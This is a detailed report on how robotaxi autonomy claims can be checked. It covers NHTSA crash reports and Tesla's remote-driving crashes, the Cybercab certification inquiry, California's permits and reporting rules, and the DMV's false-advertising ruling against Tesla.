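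Another field gives the type of driver or operator, with options that include a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both, and nobody. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which contains the definitions for the previous version of the order, defines "Remote" as covering anyone outside the vehicle who can drive it, perform the fallback or give assistance. A "Remote" entry can therefore describe either someone steering the car or someone who was available to give it advice.

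Only the narrative, a free-text account written by the company, can show which of those two cases occurred. It is also one of three fields that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). NHTSA tells companies to limit confidentiality claims to specific information, but it withholds whatever they mark until its chief counsel rules on the request. A company can therefore keep the software version, the driving conditions and the role of any remote person from the public, at least for a while, though all three are needed to check an autonomy claim.

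NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The reports are more complete for robotaxis than for driver assistance because an ADS usually records and transmits a lot of data, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

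### Tesla's 17 narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. For most of the following year, it marked all its ADS crash narratives confidential, the only ADS operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the narratives to assess its progress. In May 2026, it dropped the confidentiality claim and filed new versions of its old reports.

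The 17 narratives cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. All of them involved a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor on board, and in two of them a remote operator was driving:

- In July 2025 the car had stopped at the side of a street and would not move on, so the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment.
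- In January 2026 a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over from a standstill and drove straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front of the car.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relays TechCrunch's reading of the same records, describes both crashes the same way and adds that neither car had passengers.

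The narratives fit what Tesla told Markey in 2026 about its remote driving, because both cars had stopped before the operator took control and both speeds were below the 10 mph limit. They fit less well with Tesla's stated purpose for remote driving, which is to avoid waiting for a first responder or employee to reach a stuck car. In both crashes, an employee was already inside the car.

Most of the other crashes say little about the quality of Tesla's system. Grouping the 17 narratives by what happened gives these totals:

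| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The system hit a stationary object or a parked vehicle | 5 |
| A remote driver hit an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road and made contact with the car | 1 |
| Uneven pavement punctured a tyre, which then touched a kerb | 1 |

In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the Tesla was stopped, usually at a red light or a stop sign. Electrek, which had repeatedly criticized the redactions, concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, and the table supports that. The five that look like system errors involved a chain across a car park entrance, a protruding trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and the bed of a parked tow truck. None happened above 18 mph. Tesla wrote all of these accounts, so this division of blame depends on the accuracy of its descriptions.

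The redactions had therefore hidden much evidence in Tesla's favour, along with the two crashes that bear most directly on its autonomy. A rear-end collision at a red light helps in judging safety but reveals almost nothing about whether the car needs people. In the fence and barricade crashes, a person was driving, so the system can hardly be blamed for the impact, but the person was driving because the car had got stuck or needed help finding its way.

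Redaction is still a problem in the driver-assistance records. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal files about fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly engaged.

### Five crashes under remote control

In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Houston stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While a remote operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* identified this as the first of Tesla's 22 ADS crash reports to list the operator type as "Remote".

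Under NHTSA's definition, "Remote" also covers someone who could only give assistance, so that entry isn't quite the admission of remote driving that Electrek takes it to be. Tesla's narrative is better evidence of remote driving, though its wording is ambiguous. Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator" and describes the ADS as "being supported remotely", but also writes that the operator made contact with the stump, which suggests the operator was doing more than giving advice.

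By November, NHTSA's files held five narratives of crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control, and the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. In two reports, according to Motorhead, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the operator-type field.

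The total of five is one newsletter's reading of the files, but Electrek's earlier reporting supports part of it. If the Houston report was the first that Tesla coded as remote, then Tesla did not code the fence and barricade reports that way, and they are presumably Motorhead's two. Anyone who searched the public data for "Remote" would have missed both. NHTSA's definitions include a category for vehicles with both an in-vehicle and a remote operator, which would have suited these crashes. Tesla's filings contain at least one other error of this kind. In a June 2026 report from Austin, Tesla's narrative describes the car coming to a stop, but the field for its movement before the crash reads "Backing".

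Motorhead also notes that Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. The 30-second window could explain this apparent contradiction. A researcher who counts every ADS-engaged crash as one in which the software was driving will misclassify some of them.

The newsletter found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This is consistent with both companies' statements that their remote staff only advise. The evidence is weaker than the number of reports makes it seem, because the companies write the crash narratives themselves and a person could drive a car remotely many times without crashing.

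The five crashes show that humans sometimes drive Tesla's robotaxis. A claim that the cars are Level 4 could still be true, as Motorhead acknowledges, because SAE allows a remote driver to move a car that has already brought itself to a safe stop.

### Why crashes do not give a rate

The federal reporting order covers only crashes, so a remote driver who frees a stuck car without hitting anything creates no report. That is why, as Electrek observes, every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. The order also omits remote advisers' mistakes that don't lead to a crash. For example, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in January 2026 after a remote assistant's error, but such a violation is not reportable unless there is a collision.

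To get from crashes to the frequency of remote driving, one would need to know how often a remote-driving session ends in a reportable crash. Suppose that chance is *p*, and that a fleet has *C* such crashes in *M* miles. The number of sessions is then about *C*/*p*, and the average distance between them is *pM*/*C*. Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless fleet at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, and counts three of the five crashes since Tesla began removing safety monitors that January. With *C* = 3 and *M* = 2 million, the results are:

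| Chance that a session ends in a reportable crash | Number of sessions | Miles between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 67,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 670 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 67 |

Tesla does not publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. Even if *p* were known, three crashes are so few that the true figures could be several times higher or lower. In the top row, cars rarely need a remote driver to rescue them, while in the bottom row a car that covers 200 miles a day needs a remote driver about three times a day.

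Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, 19 with a safety monitor and 24 without, so remote drivers were in control in about one in nine. If remote driving is a last resort at walking or jogging pace, it must account for a tiny fraction of the fleet's miles. Either remote driving leads to far more crashes per mile than the system's own driving, or people do more of it than "last resort" suggests. The first explanation is plausible by itself, since a remote driver takes over only when the car is already in a difficult spot.

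### NHTSA's questions to Tesla

Before Tesla's robotaxi service opened, NHTSA asked the company for information about human interventions. *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), a letter from NHTSA's defects office dated May 8, 2025, contains nine numbered questions. The letter was part of an existing investigation into crashes in poor visibility, but most of the questions would suit any robotaxi company and, with small changes, other machines. The table groups the questions most relevant to autonomy.

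| Subject | What NHTSA asked |
|---|---|
| Claimed level | Which system the robotaxis will use, and which SAE level Tesla assigns it for crash reporting |
| Supervision | Whether and how Tesla will monitor the vehicles in real time, and what staff in the car and elsewhere are responsible for |
| Remote control | Whether Tesla will use remote driving or remote assistance, and the limits on what remote input can make the car do |
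| ODD | The permitted conditions, which of them the system monitors, which of them only staff monitor, and how the car responds when it leaves them |
| Interventions | How Tesla defines and counts interventions from inside the car and from elsewhere, and its current figures |
| Failure | How the car reaches a stable stop after a crash or a fault, and what Tesla does next |
| Readiness | What evidence and thresholds Tesla uses to decide that the system can run with supervision and without it, and who makes the decision |

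The question about who monitors the ODD is unusually useful. A company can truthfully list "no heavy fog" among its operating conditions without mentioning that the car cannot recognize heavy fog and relies on an employee to notice it. A general question about remote assistance might not reveal that the car depends on a person to know when it should stop driving.

NHTSA's questions about readiness are also hard to answer vaguely. Tesla had to explain how it would judge the system fit for supervised use and, separately, for unsupervised use, and to name the people accountable for the decision. If a company sets a threshold before removing its safety monitors, an investigator can later check whether the system had met it. For each answer, Tesla also had to give the source of the information and the date it was last gathered, which helps when the software changes every few weeks.

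The weakest part of NHTSA's letter is its request for intervention figures. NHTSA let Tesla define an intervention and choose the units, so even a complete answer might not be comparable with another company's. It would have been useful to ask, as Markey later did, for the share of remote sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. The letter also asked mostly for descriptions and plans. An auditor would want a sample of logs from after the launch, because a company may not use its remote staff as it intended.

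NHTSA set a deadline of June 19, 2025 for Tesla's answers, which Tesla asked it to keep confidential. The regulator may therefore have had intervention figures for the robotaxis since the summer of 2025, while the public learned of the first remote-driving crash almost a year later. NHTSA can act on confidential answers, but nobody outside can compare them with Tesla's advertising.

### Crash reports that arrived months late

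All the counts above depend on companies reporting their crashes on time. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, dated October 10, 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating many reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. The letter lists more than 100 of these reports. NHTSA calls this type of investigation an audit query.

The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash, so a report filed long after a crash may still be on time. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash. It also asked Tesla to explain the sources it had given for its knowledge, which included "Employee Verbal Notification", "Data Privacy Request" and "Internal Data Process Review". The last matters most for the deadline, because if a crash was in Tesla's own data before anyone reviewed it, NHTSA would need to decide whether Tesla had notice all along.

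In the letter, NHTSA cited preliminary information suggesting that communication problems with modules in the cars had affected some reports. It also understood that certain data sources had failed to flag crashes the way Tesla intended, and that the company was working back through older data. It asked whether that work was finished and which sources might still be incomplete. NHTSA had also read in a newspaper about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had reportedly blamed on a drunk driver, and asked why Tesla had not reported it under the order. Tesla had until November 21, 2025 to reply.

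For anyone checking autonomy claims, the inquiry means that a crash count from the public files is a minimum and may rise as old crashes come to light. Missing reports are probably less of a problem for remote driving than for driver assistance. A privately owned car with a broken connection can crash without the manufacturer knowing, but a remote operator who drives a robotaxi into a fence works for the company and is watching. The company would find it much harder to blame a missing report of that crash on a faulty module.

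### The Cybercab and its missing controls

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page opening summary, estimates that there are 1,000 vehicles and describes them as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". Tesla had certified that the vehicles met every applicable safety standard, and NHTSA wanted to know how much that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply.

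Zoox took a different route with its own robotaxi. It petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

A week after opening the query, NHTSA issued a special order, which Tesla was legally required to answer under oath. Lambert reports that in the tenth of the order's 21 requests, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla believes do not apply to a car without a driver. Some standards are hard to reconcile with the Cybercab. For example, Rivers (2026) points out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the braking standard requires a foot control.

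NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Rivers explains that this could conflict with other rules, which forbid a manufacturer to disable required safety equipment. The word "permanently" in the opening summary also leaves open the possibility of detachable controls. Scott (2026), in *NHTSA Presses Tesla (NASDAQ*, described the regulator as pressing Tesla on whether a human can drive the Cybercab at all.

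A missing steering wheel is good evidence that nobody on board is driving during the trip, though passengers will naturally take it as proof that the car drives itself. If staff can plug in a set of controls, a person may still drive the car around the depot or away from a breakdown. Cabin controls, whether fixed or removable, also have no bearing on remote driving, which needs only a data connection and software that accepts the commands. Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. An investigator would still have to read the crash narratives to find out who was driving in each.

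The dispute is about equipment, so its outcome will not settle how autonomous the Cybercab is. A fully autonomous car could break the braking standard by having no pedal, and a car could comply even if a remote person always drove it. But Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a vehicle that does the whole driving task itself. If it does, its legal position would depend on an autonomy claim made under oath, and the record of remote driving would become relevant to that claim.

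Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Rivers reported on November 6 that Tesla had replied, but the public version of its response is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Tesla voluntarily released the narratives after a year of similar secrecy, and NHTSA can reject a confidentiality claim that it finds too broad.

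### Rules in preparation

NHTSA is rewriting the standards that make the Cybercab's certification doubtful. When it opened the investigation, it said it had begun work on eight sets of rules over the previous year, including rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. It also said the existing standards would stay in force until it finished. A June 2026 proposal would remove the brake-pedal requirement for automated vehicles, according to Richman's *New Law Could Let Tesla Ship Cars With No Brake Pedals Installed* (2026). The following month, Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) covered federal plans that could allow robotaxis without steering wheels.

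The four subjects NHTSA named all concern vehicle equipment. New rules on them could make a car like the Cybercab plainly legal, but they would not require its maker to disclose how often a person drives it remotely. In March 2026, Markey said he was preparing legislation that would include reporting requirements. Companies' duty to report crashes under NHTSA's order, issued on April 24, 2025, ends in April 2028 unless the agency extends it.

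## What California requires before and after a driverless permit

A robotaxi company needs no federal approval before it puts a new vehicle on the road, but in California it needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it and charge them. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that require companies to report much more information about remote staff but no longer require them to count every time a test driver takes over.

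### Three permits from the DMV

A company tests with a driver, then without one, and then applies for deployment, which means selling the vehicle or charging for its services. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the deployment permit. The table gives the main requirements for cars. Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage.

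| Permit | Driver's seat | Autonomous miles needed first | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over at once | None on public roads, but tests under controlled conditions | That it can pay $5 million in damages |
| Driverless testing | Empty | 50,000 with a test driver | That the car can operate with the seat empty and meets SAE Level 4 or 5 |
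| Deployment | Empty, or a user ready to take over at Level 3 | 50,000 with the seat empty, or with a test driver at Level 3 | That its testing satisfies the DMV that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" |

The rules set no pass mark for those miles. An applicant reports its recent crashes, failures and hard braking, and the DMV judges the result. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". Even 50,000 miles without a failure would prove little, because the true rate could still be one failure in about 17,000 miles (dividing three by the mileage, as before). At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would have about 240 failures a week.

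The safety case is more informative about autonomy. All applicants must now describe one covering 14 areas, which for driverless vehicles include remote operations. The company must explain what makes a car call for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, the average and maximum delay on the connection, and what the car does if the connection fails. It must also send the DMV photographs of the controls that remote staff use. A photograph of a steering wheel and pedals would be evidence against a company's claim that its staff only advise. But the company doesn't have to include how often its cars call for help, and it can redact confidential business information from the public version.

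"Driverless" in these rules means that nobody is in the driver's seat. A company may still use remote drivers, provided they meet the DMV's conditions. So a driverless permit is good evidence for the weakest of the three claims a robotaxi company might make, that the seat is empty. The permit adds only the company's own certification that its system is Level 4 as evidence for the stronger claim that no human drives the car, even remotely. That certification is stronger evidence than an advertisement because the DMV reviews the application and can suspend the permit.

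A company must also apply again, usually after another 25,000 miles of testing, before making any of seven kinds of change, such as adding an area, a higher speed or a different vehicle model. A new software version is not one of the seven. The permit is therefore tied to a company, a vehicle and a set of conditions, and the driving software may have changed many times since the DMV looked at it.

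### Permission to carry passengers

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists four kinds of passenger permit: pilot and deployment, each with or without a driver. Pilot permits do not allow fares, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, an August 2026 article in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy. The article reported that Waymo was the only company running a paid robotaxi service in California, with 315,000 paid trips a week in June.

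CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* shows that a company seeks driverless deployment authority through an advice letter, a formal request that others can protest. Waymo filed one in January 2026 about its passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. In May it added information on keeping out unaccompanied children and protecting riders during disruptions, and CPUC (2026) approved the plan on August 14. These passenger safety requirements are sensible for a taxi company, but they have little to do with whether a person or software is driving.

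The California DMV currently lists 26 companies that may test with a driver, six that may test without one and four that may deploy. The table combines the DMV's lists from October and November 2026 with the newsletter's account of passenger permits in August, and adds Tesla for comparison.

| Company | Driverless testing | Deployment | Passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Paid driverless rides |
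| Zoox | Yes | Yes | Pilot, no fares |
| Nuro | Yes | Yes, in two counties | Pilot, no fares |
| Tensor | Yes | No | Pilot, no fares |
| WeRide | Yes | No | Pilot, no fares |
| Mercedes-Benz | No | Yes, on certain highways by day at up to 40 mph | None listed |
| Tesla | No | No | Charter permit, with human drivers |

The sixth company with a driverless testing permit is AutoMo, which is allowed to test in parts of San Francisco and Sunnyvale. Mercedes-Benz has a deployment permit but no driverless testing permit, so its deployment permit must be for cars with a person in the driver's seat. A deployment permit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company's cars operate without a human driver.

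A company can also be at different stages with the two agencies. Nuro has DMV permission to deploy, but the passenger permit the CPUC gave it in 2026 was a pilot permit with a driver, as Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reported.

Tesla runs a Bay Area service called Robotaxi with a human in the driver's seat. Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, said in March that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to Electrek (2026). Tesla holds a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company gets, which lets it charge for rides in cars that people drive. The permit does not require the safety reports and quarterly filings that Waymo and Zoox have to submit. The DMV's autonomous vehicle rules start at Level 3, so they do not stop Tesla's drivers from using Level 2 driver assistance.

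Tesla also has a DMV permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* listed "Tesla" in March 2025, and the current version lists "Tesla Robotaxi LLC." But Tesla cannot use the testing permit for its paid service, because the testing rules forbid a company to charge the public for rides in a test vehicle. Its right to collect fares therefore depends on the cars used for paid trips not counting as autonomous vehicles. If they did, Tesla would need a deployment permit, which it does not have.

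### Who decides whether a vehicle is autonomous

Tesla has taken this position before. It told the DMV that "Full Self-Driving" was a Level 2 feature, which placed the feature outside the rules for autonomous vehicles. Widen and Koopman disputed the Level 2 label.

The 2026 rules give the California DMV an explicit basis for rejecting a manufacturer's label. To decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, the DMV "may rely on any relevant information available to the department", such as demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators, and media sources. The DMV added these examples in December 2025 to show companies what it might use, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

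Another regulator's files are probably the most useful of the three. Tesla reports its Austin robotaxi crashes to NHTSA as crashes of an automated driving system. If its Bay Area cars run the same software, the DMV could ask why the system is automated driving in Texas and driver assistance in California. It would not be enough for Tesla to answer that the California cars have a human in the driver's seat, because under the new rules a car can still be an autonomous test vehicle if a person monitors it and takes over when it fails. Tesla would have to show that the two systems differ in design or capability.

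A demonstration shows directly what a car can do, but the company picks the route and the day. News reports vary a lot as evidence. A video of an empty driver's seat doesn't rule out a remote driver. An interview in which an executive describes the product's purpose might matter more than it seems, because purpose is part of the definition.

The definition is not entirely clear about the role of intent, though. One sentence describes an autonomous vehicle as "capable of operating" without a person controlling or monitoring it, while the next describes it as "capable or designed with the goal" of meeting Level 3, 4 or 5. If the goal is enough, a driver-assistance product whose maker promises full autonomy one day might need a testing permit now. If the car must already be capable, the testing rules don't cover an early prototype until it works, though it surely needs them more before then.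 The clause lets the DMV judge a company's intent for itself, but intent remains relevant.

The same definition governs advertising. A manufacturer may not advertise a vehicle for sale or lease as autonomous unless it meets the definition and the manufacturer holds a permit. (The DMV has also brought a case against Tesla over its marketing.)

### Rules for remote staff

California now treats remote drivers much like test drivers. The company must identify each one to the DMV, which issues individual permits. A remote driver must have held a licence for three years with an almost clean record, and have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must also describe which remote driving tasks it may assign and when.

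Remote assistants need a valid driver's licence and training for each type of request, but they do not need a DMV permit. An earlier draft would have required one. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped this requirement because assistants do not perform the driving task or the fallback, and because permits for staff who change jobs often would burden companies.

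Remote driver permits create a record that can be compared with a company's claims. A company that says nobody ever drives its cars remotely should have no such permits, and one with 200 is at least prepared to do a lot of remote driving, though the number would not show how often anyone does. For remote assistants, the company must tell the DMV how it decides how many to have available, which would help the DMV calculate an upper limit on human attention like the one for Waymo's 70 agents.

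The boundary between remote assistance and remote driving is still a problem. California's definition of a remote assistant includes someone who alerts the system that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. To do that, a person may have to watch the road for dangers the car has missed, which is part of the driving task. An employee who watches camera feeds for fog and tells the cars when to pull over could therefore count as an assistant and need no permit.

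### Why the DMV dropped disengagement reports

Until the 2026 rules, companies with testing permits also had to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to human driving. MOVEMNT's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* explains that the annual reports described where and in what conditions people took control. Test miles rose to more than 9 million in 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

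The figures give a count of human interventions and the miles driven. Waymo's figures for 2020 come to about one disengagement in 29,000 miles, or almost five months of driving at 200 miles a day. The rate depends on what a company counts as a disengagement, so the figures are less useful for checking an autonomy claim than they first appeared.

The DMV's descriptions of what companies had to count differ slightly. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Its announcement of the February 2026 report describes incidents in which a safety driver took over because of "technical failure or other concerns". A driver taking over to go to lunch would fit the first description but not the second. If companies differed on whether to count such takeovers, their numbers were not comparable.

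The choice of roads also had a large effect. A system might need a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles on the freeway. If its maker drives it 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 on the freeway, it can expect 14.5 takeovers, or one per 6,900 miles. If the maker instead drives the same system 90,000 miles downtown and 10,000 on the freeway, it can expect 90.5 takeovers, or one per 1,100 miles, which is about six times the rate.

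Publishing the number of interventions also gives companies a reason to discourage them. A cautious test driver who takes over early makes the system look worse than one who waits to see whether the car will correct itself, though waiting puts people nearby at some risk. The reports also covered only testing, so they missed most of the driving behind Waymo's claim of autonomy.

The DMV says it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says that companies collectively opposed a plan to expand the reports, arguing that other measures were more closely connected to safety, and that it agreed with them. It wanted data on failures rather than on "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

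That is a good argument about safety but a weaker one about autonomy. If a test driver takes over at every difficult junction as a precaution, nothing has failed and nobody is in danger, but the car has not shown that it can cross those junctions alone. A fixed definition, with routine takeovers in their own column, might have been a better response to the inconsistent counts.

### What companies report instead

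Four measures replace the old count. Companies must also send the DMV the full crash reports they file with NHTSA.

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Mileage | Miles in autonomous mode, for each vehicle | All permit holders |
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system driving reliably | Testing with a driver; Level 3 deployment |
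| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing; Level 4 and 5 deployment |
| Hard braking | The system cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |

Companies report monthly on testing and quarterly on deployment. They must report system failures even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without the takeover.

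Some of the new rules took effect immediately and others later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency response rules began on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. From the same date, police could send a company a notice when its car appeared to break a traffic law. The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the regulations took effect, which was August 26 if the regulations took effect on the day they were adopted. In that case, the first full month was September, with most of its reports due on October 15. The first quarterly reports cover July to September.

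Federal crash data leave out violations without a collision, such as the school bus incident in Austin. California's police notices partly fill this gap. An officer who sees such a violation can now issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. The officer confirms that the automation was on, but the required details do not include whether a remote assistant had just told the car to proceed, so the DMV would have to ask.

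### Which human help the new reports reveal

The new and old reports have different purposes, so the fairest way to compare them is by what each would record in particular situations. The middle column uses the DMV's broad description of the old rule.

| Situation | Old disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the test driver takes over | Yes | Yes |
| The test driver takes over because the car is handling a junction badly | Yes | Only if the company considers it a malfunction |
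| A remote assistant gives a driverless car a path around roadworks | No | No |
| A remote driver moves a driverless car that is stuck in a traffic lane | Probably, but only in testing | Yes |
| A remote driver moves a driverless car that has stopped at the kerb | Probably, but only in testing | No |
| A crew collects a driverless car that is blocking a lane | Unclear | Yes |

The second row again lets companies choose what to count. A bad decision at a junction could be a software malfunction, or it could come from working software that isn't good enough yet. The list of causes that companies choose from includes construction and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV wants a broad reading, but the word "malfunction" gives some support to a company that prefers a narrow one.

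The immobilization reports are the most valuable addition. For each incident, the company must state how long the car was stopped before someone drove it, whether a remote assistant had tried to help, and how the car was moved, with separate options for a remote driver, an employee at the scene, a first responder and a tow truck. Combined with mileage, these reports show how often cars in both commercial and test fleets need to be rescued, remotely or in person. They also include cases where a remote driver frees a car from a traffic lane without hitting anything, which federal crash reports miss.

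The record would miss some cases. In Tesla's fence crash in Austin, the car had stopped at the side of the street before the remote operator took over, so it might not have counted as in a traffic lane. The form includes an option for a car that moved at a remote assistant's command, which seems to fit a tool like Waymo's 2 mph nudge. But the definition requires that someone retrieve or drive the car, so a company could reasonably leave those nudges out.

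Remote advice is the largest omission. If a Waymo car in the San Francisco power cut stood in a junction for ten minutes, then drove off by itself after an agent answered, the stop would not count as an immobilization under the DMV's definition. The CPUC's two-minute definition of a stoppage fits that case better because it covers any outside assistance. Neither definition covers a ten-second answer, so a car could receive prompt advice on every block and still have a clean DMV record.

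A low immobilization rate supports the claim that people rarely have to rescue the cars, but it provides almost no evidence about how often people advise them. To learn more about a particular incident, the DMV can demand a full description and video from the company. One ground for opening an inquiry is a credible report on a publicly accessible platform, which could include a passenger's video.

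## What enforcement cases and surveys show about product names

The California DMV spent more than four years pursuing Tesla over two product names, "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and in December 2025 it found both misleading. Tesla classed the features as driver assistance, so both sides agreed that a driver had to watch the road, but they disagreed about what the names led people to believe. Crash reports and permits don't show this, so the case depended on consumer law and, to some extent, on surveys.

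### The accusation

Tesla holds one DMV licence to build cars in California and another to sell them, and the DMV can suspend or revoke either for misleading advertising. In California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), which it served on July 28, 2022, the department challenged four pieces of text, mainly from Tesla's website:

- The name "Autopilot".
- The name "Full Self-Driving Capability".
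- A sentence describing a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".
- A description of a journey in which the owner gets in, names a destination (or says nothing and lets the car look at her calendar), steps out at the entrance and leaves the car to park itself.

Of the four, the journey is closest to a checkable autonomy claim because it has a task with a start and an end. The names don't specify such a task, so the DMV had to argue about what they implied.

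California forbids car sellers to make untrue or misleading statements in advertisements, or statements that have no basis in fact. The DMV alleged that Tesla's labels presented the cars as autonomous vehicles, which they were not. It also tried to head off an obvious defence. Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the "currently enabled features" needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. According to the DMV, a disclaimer that contradicts the main claim is itself misleading and does not cure the violation. (The department's later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, presumably because it had amended them.)

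Tesla's early defences had little to do with what buyers believed. It argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). InsideEVs reported that Tesla also argued the DMV had investigated the "Autopilot" branding in 2014 without acting and had left any ban on the term "self-driving" out of its draft regulations. The DMV's inaction might make the case unfair to Tesla, but it doesn't make the names clearer to customers. In June 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

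### What the judge found

An administrative law judge heard the case from July 21 to 25, 2025. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that such a judge takes evidence and reads both sides' filings when a regulator wants to discipline a licence holder, but that the proceeding is not a full civil trial. The DMV had the burden of proof. According to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*, it planned to call two witnesses, neither of them a customer: an officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert on automation who sits on an SAE standards committee.

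The judge in the DMV's case against Tesla considered what a reasonable consumer would probably believe after reading the advertising. In a passage quoted by the Daily Dot, she concluded that such a consumer would wrongly expect a car with Full Self-Driving Capability to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. She also wrote that the department's authority over advertising does not depend on evidence that a particular advertisement deceived or harmed anyone, according to *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*.

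The judge reached different findings on the two names. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* gives the fullest account; the outlet is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing but quotes the decision at some length. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla has long compared "Autopilot" to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles much of the flying while a pilot stays in charge, and the judge accepted that this name was not unambiguously false. She still found it misleading, because a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car doesn't need the driver's undivided attention. A company can therefore break the rule with a word that is accurate in one of its ordinary senses.

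Tesla argued that the sentence about trips with "no action required" described what it intended for the future. The judge rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. SAE levels depend on design intent, so stating a plan to remove the driver also weakens Tesla's case that the feature is Level 2 and needs no permit as an autonomous vehicle.

Tesla's better argument is that it warns customers. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company says its marketing and manuals repeatedly state that the systems are not autonomous, and that nobody can buy or use them without seeing this. If so, few owners can have driven the cars without learning it. But advertisements influence people earlier, by persuading them to visit the website or a showroom. The phrase "currently enabled features" also allowed readers to infer that the car would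 need no supervision after a few more updates.

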